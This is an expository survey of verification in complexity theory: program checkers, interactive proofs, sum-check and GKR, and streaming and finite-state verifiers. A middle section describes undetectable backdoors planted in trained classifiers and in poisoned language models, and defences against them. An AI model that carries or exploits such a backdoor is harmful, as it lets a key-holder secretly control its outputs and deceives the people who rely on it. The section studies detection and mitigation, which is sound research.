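Ordinary software also produces untrusted answers. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, a set of slides, describes asking the mathematics package Mathematica 4.2 for the smallest x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2. Mathematica returned x = 2. Substituting 2 into the first condition exposes the mistake. The slides recommend certifying programs, which return a witness with each answer so that a separate, simpler program can check the answer.

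Many programs return only the answer. For these, Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, introduced the program checker. A checker for a function f is a randomised algorithm that receives a program P and an input x, and may also run P on other inputs. For any chosen k, it must satisfy two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker passes it with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.
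- If P(x) differs from f(x), the checker reports a fault with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

If P is right on x but wrong somewhere else, the checker may accept or reject. Acceptance therefore certifies only P's answer on x, not the whole program. Arvind and colleagues restate the definition in terms of provers. A yes/no problem has a checker when both the problem and its complement have multi-prover proofs in which the honest provers only need to solve that problem.

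Matrix multiplication has a checker that doesn't need to run P again. Suppose P multiplies two 1000 × 1000 matrices A and B and returns C. Recomputing the product by the school method takes 1000 multiplications for each of a million entries, or a billion in all. Freivalds' test, from 1977, avoids this:

1. Toss a coin for each entry of a column r of 1000 zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then A by the result.
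3. Multiply C by r. Reject C if this column differs from the one in step 2.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million multiplications, so the test takes about three million. A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Entry i of the column Dr equals Dᵢⱼ × rⱼ plus terms that don't involve rⱼ, so for any outcome of the other coin flips, at most one of the two values of rⱼ makes this entry zero. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

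For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose P returns 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), step 2 gives (41, 93) and step 3 gives (41, 94), so the test catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43), so the test misses it. The test catches this error exactly when the second entry of r is 1.

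Testing with twenty independent columns brings the chance of missing an error below one in a million and takes about 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number needed to recompute the product. A verifier that recomputes the product whenever the test fails behaves much like a robust machine, except for that small chance of error. P must not be able to predict the coin flips. If P could predict that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of the claimed product and still pass the test.

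### When the prover hands over a whole model

Checkers work well when the user cares about one answer at a time, but someone who buys a trained model wants to know that it behaves properly on every input.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can estimate the classifier's accuracy on applications it kept back, but this reveals little about rare inputs. The company may have planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism with a secret key. Whoever holds the key can alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

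Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the bank may have no feasible way to detect a backdoor. One of their results shows that, if secure digital signatures exist, any classifier can be backdoored so that a detector that can only query the model cannot feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

In their other results, the detector can also read the weights and the training data, but these results cover only two training methods for simple networks. The result for one method depends on the assumption that Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem related to lattices, is hard. The result for the other depends on the same assumption about sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data. In both cases the company controls the random numbers used in training. All these guarantees would fail if someone found a fast algorithm for the underlying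 problem.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that stay hidden from detectors with unlimited computing power. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the 2022 guarantee from simplified networks to modern transformers and convolutional networks.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers affects the model only through the labels on training examples. Any training procedure that installs the rule must learn it from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so if the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. This argument doesn't apply to the 2022 backdoors, because they enter through the randomness of training.

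Kaneko tested the claim on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret key was a single position, and both stayed at chance when the key made the rule hard to learn. The proof assumes that the defender can inspect the model, knows the training procedure, and already has representative examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. The last assumption is demanding, because a defender who has never seen a trigger may not know there is anything to reconstruct.

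### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may not need to detect a backdoor to be safe from it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare mitigating a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their method comes from program self-correction, the same line of work that produced the linearity test for long proofs.

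Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a caller picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels the u. All three computations are correct about 61% of the time, so the majority answer over many choices of u is almost certainly the correct sum.

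An attacker can place errors on the input that matters and everything near it, so adding a little noise to the input, a defence that the 2022 paper also considers, can fail. The newer method queries the model at points that each look like an ordinary random input. The attacker cannot corrupt many of those points without lowering the model's overall accuracy, which the user can measure.

The guarantee requires nothing of the model beyond that measured accuracy. It does rely on an assumption about the true labels, which the attacker must not control. Goldwasser and colleagues treat three cases, all with uniformly distributed inputs: labels close to a linear function, to a polynomial, and to a function with a few strong Fourier components. The last group includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few input bits.

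Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn functions that depend on only log₂ n of the n input bits from random examples. A defender who can query a suspect model can produce a clean model in polynomial time, as long as the suspect model errs on at most about a 1/n² fraction of inputs. If the conjecture holds, the untrusted model is a useful hint even though an attacker may have designed it.

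In the linear case, the defender needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n. But to guarantee a prediction within δ of the clean one, the basic method needs a model accurate to within δ/20n on most inputs. The attacker can still move the prediction anywhere within that margin. If the noise in the true labels is benign, a second method, which does use labelled examples, makes the predictions right on average. The attacker can then make them more erratic but cannot push them steadily in one direction.

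No such method can work for every kind of data. If the labels have no pattern, the model's answers at other points reveal nothing about the input in question. Querying the model is then no better than collecting random labelled examples, so the defender might as well train a new model. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still lists "When is defence against backdoors possible?" among its problems. It also includes the problem of finding a natural class of functions that a defender can protect efficiently but cannot efficiently learn from scratch.

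## Weak verifiers for which the gain is proved

Most of the gains described so far depend on conjectures such as P ≠ NP. To prove that a hint helps, we have to show that no method works without it, which is only manageable when the verifier is so limited that we can analyze everything it might do. The simplest such verifier has unlimited computation, and we count only the bits of the input that it reads.

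Searching sealed records for a red mark is an example. It amounts to computing the OR of n bits, which is 1 if any of them is 1, and a hint cuts the reads from n to one. Without a hint, a verifier may have to read all n bits, because if the first n − 1 are 0, the last one still decides the answer. Tossing coins doesn't help much. On the all-zero input, a verifier that makes fewer than n/3 reads misses some particular position more than two thirds of the time. If we put a 1 there, the verifier will still answer "no" more than a third of the time, which is too often.

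Buhrman and de Wolf (2002), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, call a set of input bits a certificate if their values determine the answer whatever the other bits are. For OR on n bits, a single 1 certifies a yes answer, but certifying a no answer takes all n bits.

### Short certificates for both answers save at most a square

If both answers have short certificates, the verifier can do fairly well alone. Suppose every yes-instance has a yes-certificate of at most a bits, and every no-instance has a no-certificate of at most b bits. Then a × b reads are enough without a hint:

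1. Pick any yes-certificate of at most a bits that fits everything read so far, and read all its bits.
2. Do this b times, or stop early if no such certificate fits.
3. Answer yes if some yes-certificate still fits, and no otherwise.

On a yes-instance, the input's own yes-certificate always fits, so the answer is right. On a no-instance, every yes-certificate must contradict the input's no-certificate at some bit, since otherwise some input would satisfy both and be both a yes and a no. The verifier cannot have read that bit already, because the certificate it picked agrees with everything it has read. So in each round the verifier reads at least one new bit of the no-certificate. After b rounds it has read the whole no-certificate, and no yes-certificate fits any more.

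The bound is tight. Suppose 10,000 bits are split into 100 blocks of 100, and the question is whether every block contains a 1. This is an AND of 100 ORs, and Buhrman and de Wolf give the general example. A prover can prove a yes by pointing to a 1 in each block, or a no by pointing to a block of zeros, and either proof takes 100 reads to check. Without a hint, the only 1 in each block may be the last bit the verifier reads there, so it may have to read all 10,000 bits to know the answer.

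The robust machines of the previous section benefit from an oracle only when both answers have short witnesses. If we count only reads, such an oracle can therefore at best reduce s² reads to s. This excludes the work of finding a certificate that fits, which may take exponential time.

The argument also needs every combination of bits to be a possible input. Suppose we know that exactly one of a million records has a red mark, and the question is whether it is in the first half. A verifier can confirm a hint for either answer with one read, but without a hint it may need 500,000. The certificates "record 3 is marked" and "record 700,000 is marked" support opposite answers but have no bit in common, so they don't produce the contradiction that the proof relies on.

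### A circuit that can check parity but not compute it

A circuit can read every input bit, but it may be limited by its number of layers. One such class consists of circuits with polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate can take any number of inputs and the number of layers stays constant as n grows. In the early 1980s Ajtai and, independently, Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved that these circuits cannot compute parity, meaning whether the number of 1s in the input is odd.

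The proof is short for an AND of ORs, which has two layers. If one of the ORs leaves out an input bit, flipping that bit doesn't change the OR's output. So when that OR is false, the circuit rejects the input both before and after the flip. But one of those two inputs has an odd number of 1s, and the circuit should have accepted it. Every OR must therefore include all n bits, so each one rejects only one input. The circuit has to reject 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs, so it needs at least that many ORs, which is about 6 × 10²⁹ at n = 100.

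For more layers, the best-known tool is Håstad's switching lemma. *Decision Trees, Certificate Complexity, and Håstad's Switching Lemma* (Birnbaum, 2008) covers it together with the read-counting model above. If we fix most of the input bits at random, a few reads of the remaining bits are usually enough to compute the two lowest layers. We can then rewrite those layers so that one of them merges with the layer above. After a few rounds, hardly any of the circuit is left, but the parity still depends on every unfixed bit.

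A two-layer circuit can verify parity if it is given a hint. For the input 10110100, the prover sends the list 1,1,0,1,1,0,0,0, where each entry is the parity of the bits up to that point. The circuit checks that the first entry equals the first bit and that each later entry is the parity of the previous entry and the current bit. Each check involves at most three bits and takes at most four ORs. To verify that n bits have odd parity, the circuit also checks that the last entry is 1. The whole circuit is an AND of 4n − 1 ORs, or 399 ORs for n = 100.

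The list for 10110100 ends in 0, which proves that the number of 1s is even. To claim that the number is odd, a prover needs a list that ends in 1, such as 1,1,0,1,1,1,1,1. This list fails at the sixth entry, which should be 0 because the previous entry and the current bit are both 1.

Only one list passes, because the first check determines the first entry and each later check determines the next. The gain is strict even though the prover has no choice of message and cannot get a false claim accepted. The prover can still withhold the list, and the circuit must then output "don't know" because it has no slower method to fall back on.

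The same trick works for any polynomial-time computation. The prover lists the result of every step, and the circuit checks each step against the few results it depends on. Again, only one list passes. But the list doesn't help when a verifier is measured by how many input bits it reads. Flipping any one bit changes the parity, so a certificate for parity has to include all n bits.

### Data that passes only once

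*Annotations in Data Streams*, by Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues (2012), studies a verifier with little memory. The verifier sees items one at a time, each only once, and a prover that sees the same items adds a hint. For example, a shop with 12 products might measure how concentrated its sales are by squaring the number sold of each product and adding the squares. This sum is called the second frequency moment, or F₂. Without a prover, computing F₂ exactly for n products takes memory proportional to n.

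Chakrabarti and colleagues arrange the counts in a grid. In their example, 38 sales give these counts (the last row is worked out here for a verifier whose secret number r is 4):

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| What the verifier stores | 6 | −14 | −11 | −25 |

The protocol goes as follows:

1. Before the first sale, the verifier picks r at random and keeps it secret.
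2. In each column, exactly one polynomial of degree at most 2 takes the three counts as its values at x = 1, 2 and 3. For column A it is 2x² − 9x + 10. The verifier tracks only the polynomial's value at r. With r = 4, each sale in row 1 adds 1 to its column's number, each sale in row 2 subtracts 3, and each sale in row 3 adds 3.
3. At the end, the prover squares the four polynomials and sends their sum, 100x⁴ − 764x³ + 1947x² − 1886x + 666.
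4. The verifier evaluates this at x = 4 and gets 978, which matches 6² + 14² + 11² + 25². It then adds the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 63, 170 and 3, and outputs 236.

To claim a different total, a prover has to send a different polynomial of degree at most 4. Two such polynomials agree at no more than four points, so if the verifier picks r at random from a million possibilities, the false claim passes with probability at most four in a million. If the prover could predict that r would be 4, it could add 4 − x to the honest polynomial, and the verifier would accept 242.

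The verifier does all this arithmetic modulo a large prime, which keeps the numbers short. With a million products and a million sales, it can use a 1000 by 1000 grid. It then stores about a thousand 40-bit numbers, or 5 kilobytes, and the hint is about twice as long. The chance of accepting a wrong total is about two in a billion.

A taller grid has fewer columns, so it needs less memory but a longer hint. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that the product of the two, measured in bits, must be at least proportional to n. The argument is simplest when the hint comes at the end. A verifier without a prover could run many copies of the protocol in parallel, each with its own random numbers, and then try every possible hint of h bits on all of them. If the number of copies is proportional to h, each hint is so unlikely to make most copies wrong that, with probability at least 2/3, none of the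 2ʰ hints does. If each copy uses v bits of memory, the total is proportional to h × v, which can't be less than the memory a verifier needs without a prover. A separate proof covers provers that know the whole stream in advance.

Seeing the stream in advance doesn't help the prover with F₂, but it helps greatly with the median. The prover can then state the median at the start, and the verifier only has to count how many items are smaller and how many are larger. If the prover sees each item only as it arrives, the product of the hint length and the verifier's memory must be at least proportional to the length of the stream.

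*New Verification Schemes for Frequency-Based Functions on Data Streams* (Ghosh, 2020) gives a method for finding the number of distinct items, or any other sum of a function of the counts. Both the hint and the memory are at most proportional to n^(2/3) log n bits. A hint helps very little with some other questions. *Annotations for Sparse Data Streams* (Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues, 2013) shows that when a string of n bits with only about log n ones is followed by a question about a single position, a hint reduces the total communication by at most a logarithmic factor.

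A prover that withholds help does more harm here than in most settings. If the prover sends rubbish, the verifier outputs "don't know" and can't work out the answer itself, because the data it would need has already gone past.

### Verifiers with a fixed amount of memory

A finite-state machine can move back and forth over its input, but it has a fixed number of internal states, however long the input is. It cannot tell whether two long strings separated by a marker are identical. According to *Finite state verifiers with constant randomness*, it still cannot do this if it can toss coins, even polynomially many times.

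With a prover the task is easy:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two strings.
2. The prover sends what it says is their common text, one letter at a time.
3. The verifier compares each letter with the string it chose.

If the strings differ, the text must disagree with at least one of them, so the verifier catches the lie with probability at least 1/2, and repeating the test raises that probability. The coin must stay secret, because a prover that saw it could send a copy of the chosen string.

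*Finite state verifiers with constant randomness* shows that finite-state verifiers with a constant number of secret coin flips can verify exactly the problems in NL, the class that a machine with logarithmic memory can decide if it reads a written hint once from left to right. If the prover sees the coin flips, these verifiers can verify only the problems that a finite-state machine can decide alone.

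In *Finite state verifiers I*, Dwork and Stockmeyer (1992) let the verifier toss any number of coins. They proved that a finite-state verifier with public coins and a prover can check strictly more problems than a coin-tossing machine can solve alone, and that keeping the coins secret lets the verifier check strictly more still. With secret coins, it can check any problem that an algorithm can solve in time 2^(cn) for some constant c.

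A finite-state verifier can do even more if it doesn't have to finish when the true answer is no. *Recursively Enumerable Languages Have Finite State Interactive Proofs* (Lipton, 1989) shows that such a verifier can confirm that any halting program halts. This is consistent with the earlier argument that undecidable problems have no checkable advice, because that argument assumed a verifier that always finishes, and this one may never reach a decision on a program that runs forever.

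A finite-state verifier also can't enforce a time limit, because it can't store a count of its steps. Gezer and Say (2025), in *P has polynomial-time finite-state verifiers*, warn that a dishonest prover may keep it looping forever. They show that such a verifier, with a constant number of secret coins and many public ones, can handle exactly the problems in P in polynomial expected time if we tolerate an arbitrarily small chance of endless looping.

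### Using the prover as a memory

A verifier with logarithmic memory can count a polynomial number of steps, so it can enforce a time limit. L is the class of problems that such a machine can solve alone. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that L = BPL, which means that random coins don't let the machine solve any more problems alone. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity*, describes the result. A later post, *Complexity and Lean* (2026), links to a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

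Random coins become useful once there is a prover, because the verifier can then store its data with the prover and test whether the data comes back unchanged. The verifier keeps only a fingerprint of the data, calculated with a secret random number r. If the verifier stores 3, 5 and 5, and r is 10, the fingerprint is (10 − 3)(10 − 5)(10 − 5) = 175. If the prover returns 4, 4 and 5 instead, the fingerprint is 6 × 6 × 5 = 180, even though both lists add up to 13. In practice the verifier works modulo a large prime, and each number also encodes where and when the verifier stored the value.

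Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the consequence for streams, which is that a verifier with logarithmic memory can follow any algorithm if the prover supplies the contents of the algorithm's memory as needed. The length of the prover's hint is proportional to the algorithm's running time plus the length of the stream, up to a logarithmic factor.

Anne Condon showed around 1990 that a polynomial-time verifier with secret coins, in conversation with a prover, can also verify the same problems with logarithmic memory as with polynomial memory. These are exactly the problems in PSPACE (see the next section). By the space hierarchy theorem, polynomial memory solves problems that logarithmic memory cannot, so the gain is strict. If all the coins are public, the verifier can verify only problems in P, and nobody has proved that P is larger than L.

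A verifier in NL may accept many different hints for the same input. For example, to confirm that one-way streets lead from one square to another, it follows the prover's route, remembering only its current position, and accepts any valid route. Fortnow reports that William Hoza proved NL = UL in November 2026. UL is the version of NL in which the verifier accepts at most one hint for each input, as in the parity example. Reinhardt and Allender had already shown how to single out one route with trusted advice. Hoza's machine computes that advice itself in logarithmic memory, so limiting the prover to one acceptable hint doesn't reduce the set of problems these verifiers can handle.

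### What remains open for polynomial time

| Verifier | Alone | With help | Is the gain proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic memory and polynomial time, secret coins, conversation | L | PSPACE | yes |
| Polynomial time, written hint | P | NP | no |
| Polynomial time, coins, conversation | BPP | PSPACE | no |
| Polynomial time, coins, several separated provers | BPP | NEXP | no |

Whether P equals PSPACE is also open. Since L differs from PSPACE and P lies between them, P must differ from at least one of the two, but nobody knows which.

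For the last row, the fair comparison is between NEXP and BPP, because a verifier that questions several provers also tosses coins. P is known to differ from NEXP, but nobody has proved that BPP does. The usual proof that more time solves more problems fails here because trying every sequence of coin tosses takes exponential time. *Towards NEXP versus BPP?* calls such questions more embarrassing than the open problems about circuits, and points out that theorists had not even separated BPP from exponential time with an NP oracle. Fortnow's post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) adds that nobody can show that every BPP problem has a deterministic algorithm faster than exponential time.

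The OR example proves a gain for polynomial-time verifiers when the data sits in a black box, or oracle. An n-bit hint identifies the marked record among 2ⁿ, while a verifier without the hint can open only polynomially many of them. But in 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed another oracle that makes P and NP equal. A proof of P ≠ NP therefore cannot relativise (hold relative to every oracle), although the theorems of Schöning and Ko do.

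In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Anthropic's proof shows that circuits that only add and multiply need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result doesn't carry over to ordinary computers because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than circuits that work on bits. A randomised algorithm can quickly tell whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero, whereas the corresponding question for logical formulas is satisfiability.

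## Interactive proofs with one prover

A polynomial-time verifier gains nothing from questioning a prover if the prover can predict every question. A deterministic verifier's questions follow from the input and the earlier answers, so the prover can work out the whole conversation in advance and send it as one message. The verifier then checks that it would have asked those questions and accepted at the end. The conversation therefore serves as a witness, and Arora and Barak conclude that deterministic conversations can verify exactly the problems in NP. The same is true of a coin-tossing verifier that must never accept a false claim, because any accepting conversation then proves the claim. To verify problems outside NP, the verifier has to ask random questions and tolerate a small chance of error.

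### Proving that two graphs differ

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one gives the other. The renumbering is a witness that they are isomorphic, but showing that they are not may mean ruling out all n! renumberings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 points. With a random question, a prover can show it in one exchange:

1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, renumbers its points at random, and sends the result.
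2. The prover says which graph it came from.
3. The verifier accepts if the prover is right.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one the verifier renumbered. If they are isomorphic, a random renumbering of one is equally likely to have come from the other, so any prover is right only half the time. As in the taste test, repeated rounds will almost certainly expose a prover that falsely claims the graphs are not isomorphic.

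The conversation convinces only the verifier that took part. Someone who reads the record later can't rule out that the verifier told the prover which graph it had picked.

Graph isomorphism is probably not one of the hardest problems in NP. Arora and Barak use this protocol to show that if it were, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

### Do the coins have to be secret?

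The graph non-isomorphism protocol above requires the verifier to keep its coins secret, because a prover that sees them can always name the right graph. Goldwasser and Sipser found a different protocol that works even if the prover sees the coins. If two graphs each have six points and no symmetries, each has 6! = 720 differently numbered versions. The set of all graphs isomorphic to either one then has 1440 members if the two graphs are not isomorphic and 720 if they are, so the prover only has to show that the set is large.

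The verifier picks a random hash function that maps each graph to one of 4096 values, picks a random target value, and announces both. The prover must find a member of the set that hashes to the target, along with the renumbering that proves it is a member. Such a member exists at least 28% of the time if the set has 1440 members, and at most 18% of the time if it has 720. About a thousand repetitions reliably separate the two cases. Seeing the verifier's random choices doesn't help the prover, because the size of the set doesn't depend on what the prover knows.

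Any protocol with secret coins and k messages has a public-coin version with at most k + 2 messages. Secret coins therefore don't make a polynomial-time verifier more powerful, although they matter a great deal for the low-memory verifiers in the previous section. The Fiat-Shamir transformation also needs public coins, because a prover can't compute the verifier's questions from a hash function if they depend on secrets.

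If the number of messages stays fixed as the input grows, two messages are enough, with the verifier sending random bits and the prover replying. Every problem that can be verified this way lies inside the polynomial hierarchy. The larger gain comes from letting the number of messages grow with the input.

### The sum-check protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised a way to check a huge sum by evaluating a polynomial at a single point. Let

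g(x, y, z) = 2x³ + xz + yz.

When each variable is 0 or 1, g has eight values, which add up to 12. Checking this directly takes eight evaluations, but with 100 variables it would take 2¹⁰⁰. The sum-check protocol takes one round per variable. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, which doesn't change the small numbers here.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 12. It leaves x open, adds up g over the four settings of y and z, and sends the result, 8X³ + 2X + 1. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 11, add up to 12. It then picks a random number, say 3, and computes the polynomial's value there, which is 223.
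2. The prover now has to show that g(3, y, z) adds up to 223 over the four settings of y and z. It leaves y open and sends 111 + Y. The verifier checks that 111 + 112 = 223, picks 5, and gets 116.
3. The prover leaves z open and sends 54 + 8Z. The verifier checks that 54 + 62 = 116, picks 4, and gets 86.
4. The verifier computes g(3, 5, 4) = 54 + 12 + 20 = 86 itself. The numbers match, so it accepts.

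Suppose the prover claims 13 instead. It can't send 8X³ + 2X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 12. It has to send a false polynomial, such as 8X³ + 3X + 1, whose value at 3 is 226 instead of 223. Now it has to defend a false claim about four terms instead of eight, and the same thing happens in the next round:

| Round | True polynomial | False polynomial | Challenge | True value | False value |
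|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 | 3 | 223 | 226 |
| 2 | 111 + Y | 111 + 4Y | 5 | 116 | 131 |
| 3 | 54 + 8Z | 54 + 23Z | 4 | 86 | 146 |

Every false polynomial passes its consistency check, but the prover ends up claiming that g(3, 5, 4) is 146. The verifier finds that the value is 86 and rejects.

A false claim goes undetected only if a random challenge is a point where the prover's false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three points, so the chance of this is at most 3/p in each round and 9/p over the three rounds. If p is about a million, the total chance is at most about nine in a million. For n variables and degree d, the bound is nd/p.

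The degree limit is essential because a polynomial of degree p − 1 can match the true one everywhere except at X = 0, so a random challenge would almost never catch a prover that sent it. As in the streaming protocol, the prover must also be unable to predict the challenges. If it knew that the first would be 3, it could claim a sum of 17, send 8X³ + X + 4, which agrees with the true polynomial at 3, and answer honestly from then on. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) builds on a computer-checked analysis of sum-check that covers every prover strategy, including those that remember all earlier challenges.

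### From formulas to polynomials

Sum-check can prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, which seemed out of reach for a written hint. The method, called arithmetisation, writes true as 1 and false as 0, and replaces logic with arithmetic:

- "x and y" becomes xy.
- "not x" becomes 1 − x.
- "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y).

The resulting polynomial is 1 on every satisfying assignment and 0 on every other, so its sum over all assignments is the number of satisfying ones. To prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, the prover shows that this sum is 0.

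For the earlier unsatisfiable formula, (x or y) and (not-x or y) and (x or not-y) and (not-x or not-y), the prover's first message is 2X − 2X², which is 0 at both 0 and 1. If the challenge is 3, the value is −12. The next message is 36Y⁴ − 72Y³ + 17Y² + 19Y − 6, whose values at 0 and 1 are both −6 and so sum to −12, as required. If the challenge is 2, the value is 100. The verifier then substitutes x = 3 and y = 2 into the four clauses, which gives −1, 4, 5 and −5. Their product is also 100, so the verifier accepts.

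In the last step, the verifier needs the full description of the formula. It can compute the formula's value at x = 3, which is not a truth value, only because it can see every clause. A black box that answers questions only about true and false inputs gives no value there. The proof therefore doesn't relativise, and Computational Complexity describes a 2026 construction of an oracle relative to which even some problems in BQP have no interactive proofs.

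For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses of three literals each, the conversation takes 100 rounds. The prime p has to exceed 2¹⁰⁰ so that a nonzero count can't equal zero modulo p, and a prime that large makes the chance of error less than one in 10²⁵. The verifier's work is modest, but a prover that follows the protocol directly has to add up about 2¹⁰⁰ terms.

### Why interactive proofs reach exactly PSPACE

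Shamir extended the method to all of PSPACE. One of the hardest problems in PSPACE is deciding whether a formula is true when "there is" and "for every" can alternate any number of times. In the arithmetic version, "there is" becomes a sum over 0 and 1, and "for every" becomes a product. The formula is true if the final number is not zero.

For example, "for every x there is a y that differs from x" uses the formula (x or y) and (not-x or not-y). Its polynomial is x when y = 0 and 1 − x when y = 1. These add up to 1 for either value of x, and the product over both values of x is 1, so the statement is true. Swapping the quantifiers gives "there is a y that differs from every x". The product over x is then y(1 − y), which is 0 at y = 0 and y = 1, so the sum is 0 and the statement is false.

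Multiplying polynomials, unlike adding them, can raise the degree. The polynomials y and 1 − y have degree 1, but their product, y − y², has degree 2. Each "for every" can double the degree, so after 100 of them the prover might have to send a polynomial with 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients. Shen's simplification of the proof avoids this by replacing y² with y, which doesn't change the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 because each equals its own square. In this example, y − y² becomes y − y, which is 0. The prover has to show that it made each replacement correctly, which takes about n² extra rounds of the same kind as before.

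Showing that interactive proofs can't go beyond PSPACE is easier. A machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations one at a time, choosing the prover's best reply at each turn and averaging over the verifier's coins. This takes exponential time, but it computes the best possible prover's chance of success. IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, therefore equals PSPACE.

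PSPACE stays the same if we exchange yes and no answers, so a prover can establish a no as well as a yes for any question in it, provided the verifier can use randomness and exchange many messages with the prover.

The honest prover for these problems also needs only polynomial memory. Arora and Barak point out that, if every PSPACE problem had polynomial-size circuits, the prover could therefore send a circuit instead of holding a conversation. For unsatisfiability, the prover described above has to count satisfying assignments, which seems harder than deciding whether there are any. Arora and Barak list whether a weaker prover would be enough as an open question.

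### Provers that do little more than the computation

An exponential-time prover is no use to someone who wants to check work done on an ordinary computer. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* that, for a computation that uses S bits of memory, the prover in the original protocols takes at least 2^(c × S log S) steps, for some constant c, even if the computation itself is fast. In a doubly efficient proof for a computation that takes T steps, the prover's time must be at most polynomial in T, and the verifier's must be much less than T.

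Matrix multiplication shows how this can work. Take the matrices from the example of Freivalds' test: A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and their product C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Treat the row and column of an entry of C as two variables, x and y, each 0 or 1. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable takes the four entries as its values:

19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy.

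This is the multilinear extension of C. At x = 2 and y = 3 it equals 100. The verifier can get this value from A and B without computing C. Extending A to "row 2" gives (5, 6), extending B to "column 3" gives (8, 10), and 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the extension of its matrix would equal 106 at this point. A single wrong entry changes the extension at almost every point. Freivalds' test with a column of zeros and ones, by comparison, misses this error half the time.

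For matrices with 1024 rows and columns, the last calculation is a sum of 1024 products. Sum-check reduces it to one product in ten rounds, and the prover sends three numbers in each. *Sable* (2026), a system for checking the output of large language models, uses this method. The prover's extra work is proportional to the number of entries in A and B, which is about two million. Computing C by the schoolbook method takes about a billion multiplications. The verifier never has to see C, which helps when C is only an intermediate result.

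Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum extended the idea in 2008 to any computation laid out as a circuit in layers, where each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. If V(b) is the value of gate b in the lower layer, the value of gate z in the layer above is the sum over all pairs b, c of

add(z, b, c) × (V(b) + V(c)) + mult(z, b, c) × V(b) × V(c).

Here add(z, b, c) is 1 if gate z adds the values of b and c, and 0 otherwise, and mult does the same for multiplication. The protocol, known as GKR, replaces all of these functions with their extensions and proceeds as follows:

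1. The prover sends the output. The verifier computes the output layer's extension at a random point.
2. Sum-check turns the claim about that point into claims about two random points in the layer below.
3. The prover sends the lower layer's polynomial along the line through those two points. The verifier picks a random point on the line, which leaves one claim.
4. They repeat this for each layer until they reach the input, where the verifier computes the value itself.

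Suppose a circuit has 1000 layers of about a million gates each. For each layer, the prover sends three numbers in each of 40 rounds of sum-check, plus 21 numbers for the line. This adds up to about 141,000 numbers for a computation with a billion gates. The verifier also has to evaluate the extensions of add and mult, which is fast only if the wiring has a short, regular description. This is another step where the verifier needs an exact specification of the computation.

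For a circuit of size T and depth D, the verifier's time is proportional to D + n, up to logarithmic factors. This is a large saving for computations that do many steps in parallel. If each step depends on the one before, D is close to T and the verifier saves almost nothing.

### Long computations with little parallelism

A prover can break up a long sequential computation by sending checkpoints, which are copies of the computer's memory at regular intervals. The verifier then has to check the segments between them. But if the prover lies in one of 1000 segments, checking ten at random misses the lie 99% of the time.

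Chen and colleagues handle many such computations at once, in a table with one row of checkpoints for each. The prover first sends a short checksum of the table. Suppose this table differs from the true one, which the computations really produce. If every table that fits the checksum differs from the true one in many rows, checking a few random rows will probably expose the lie. Otherwise, exactly one table close to the true one fits, so the checksum has committed the prover to it. That table must contain a false segment, and the verifier can test for this by running the same protocol on the shorter segments. Any table that passes both the checksum and this test must be wrong in many rows, so random checks can catch it.

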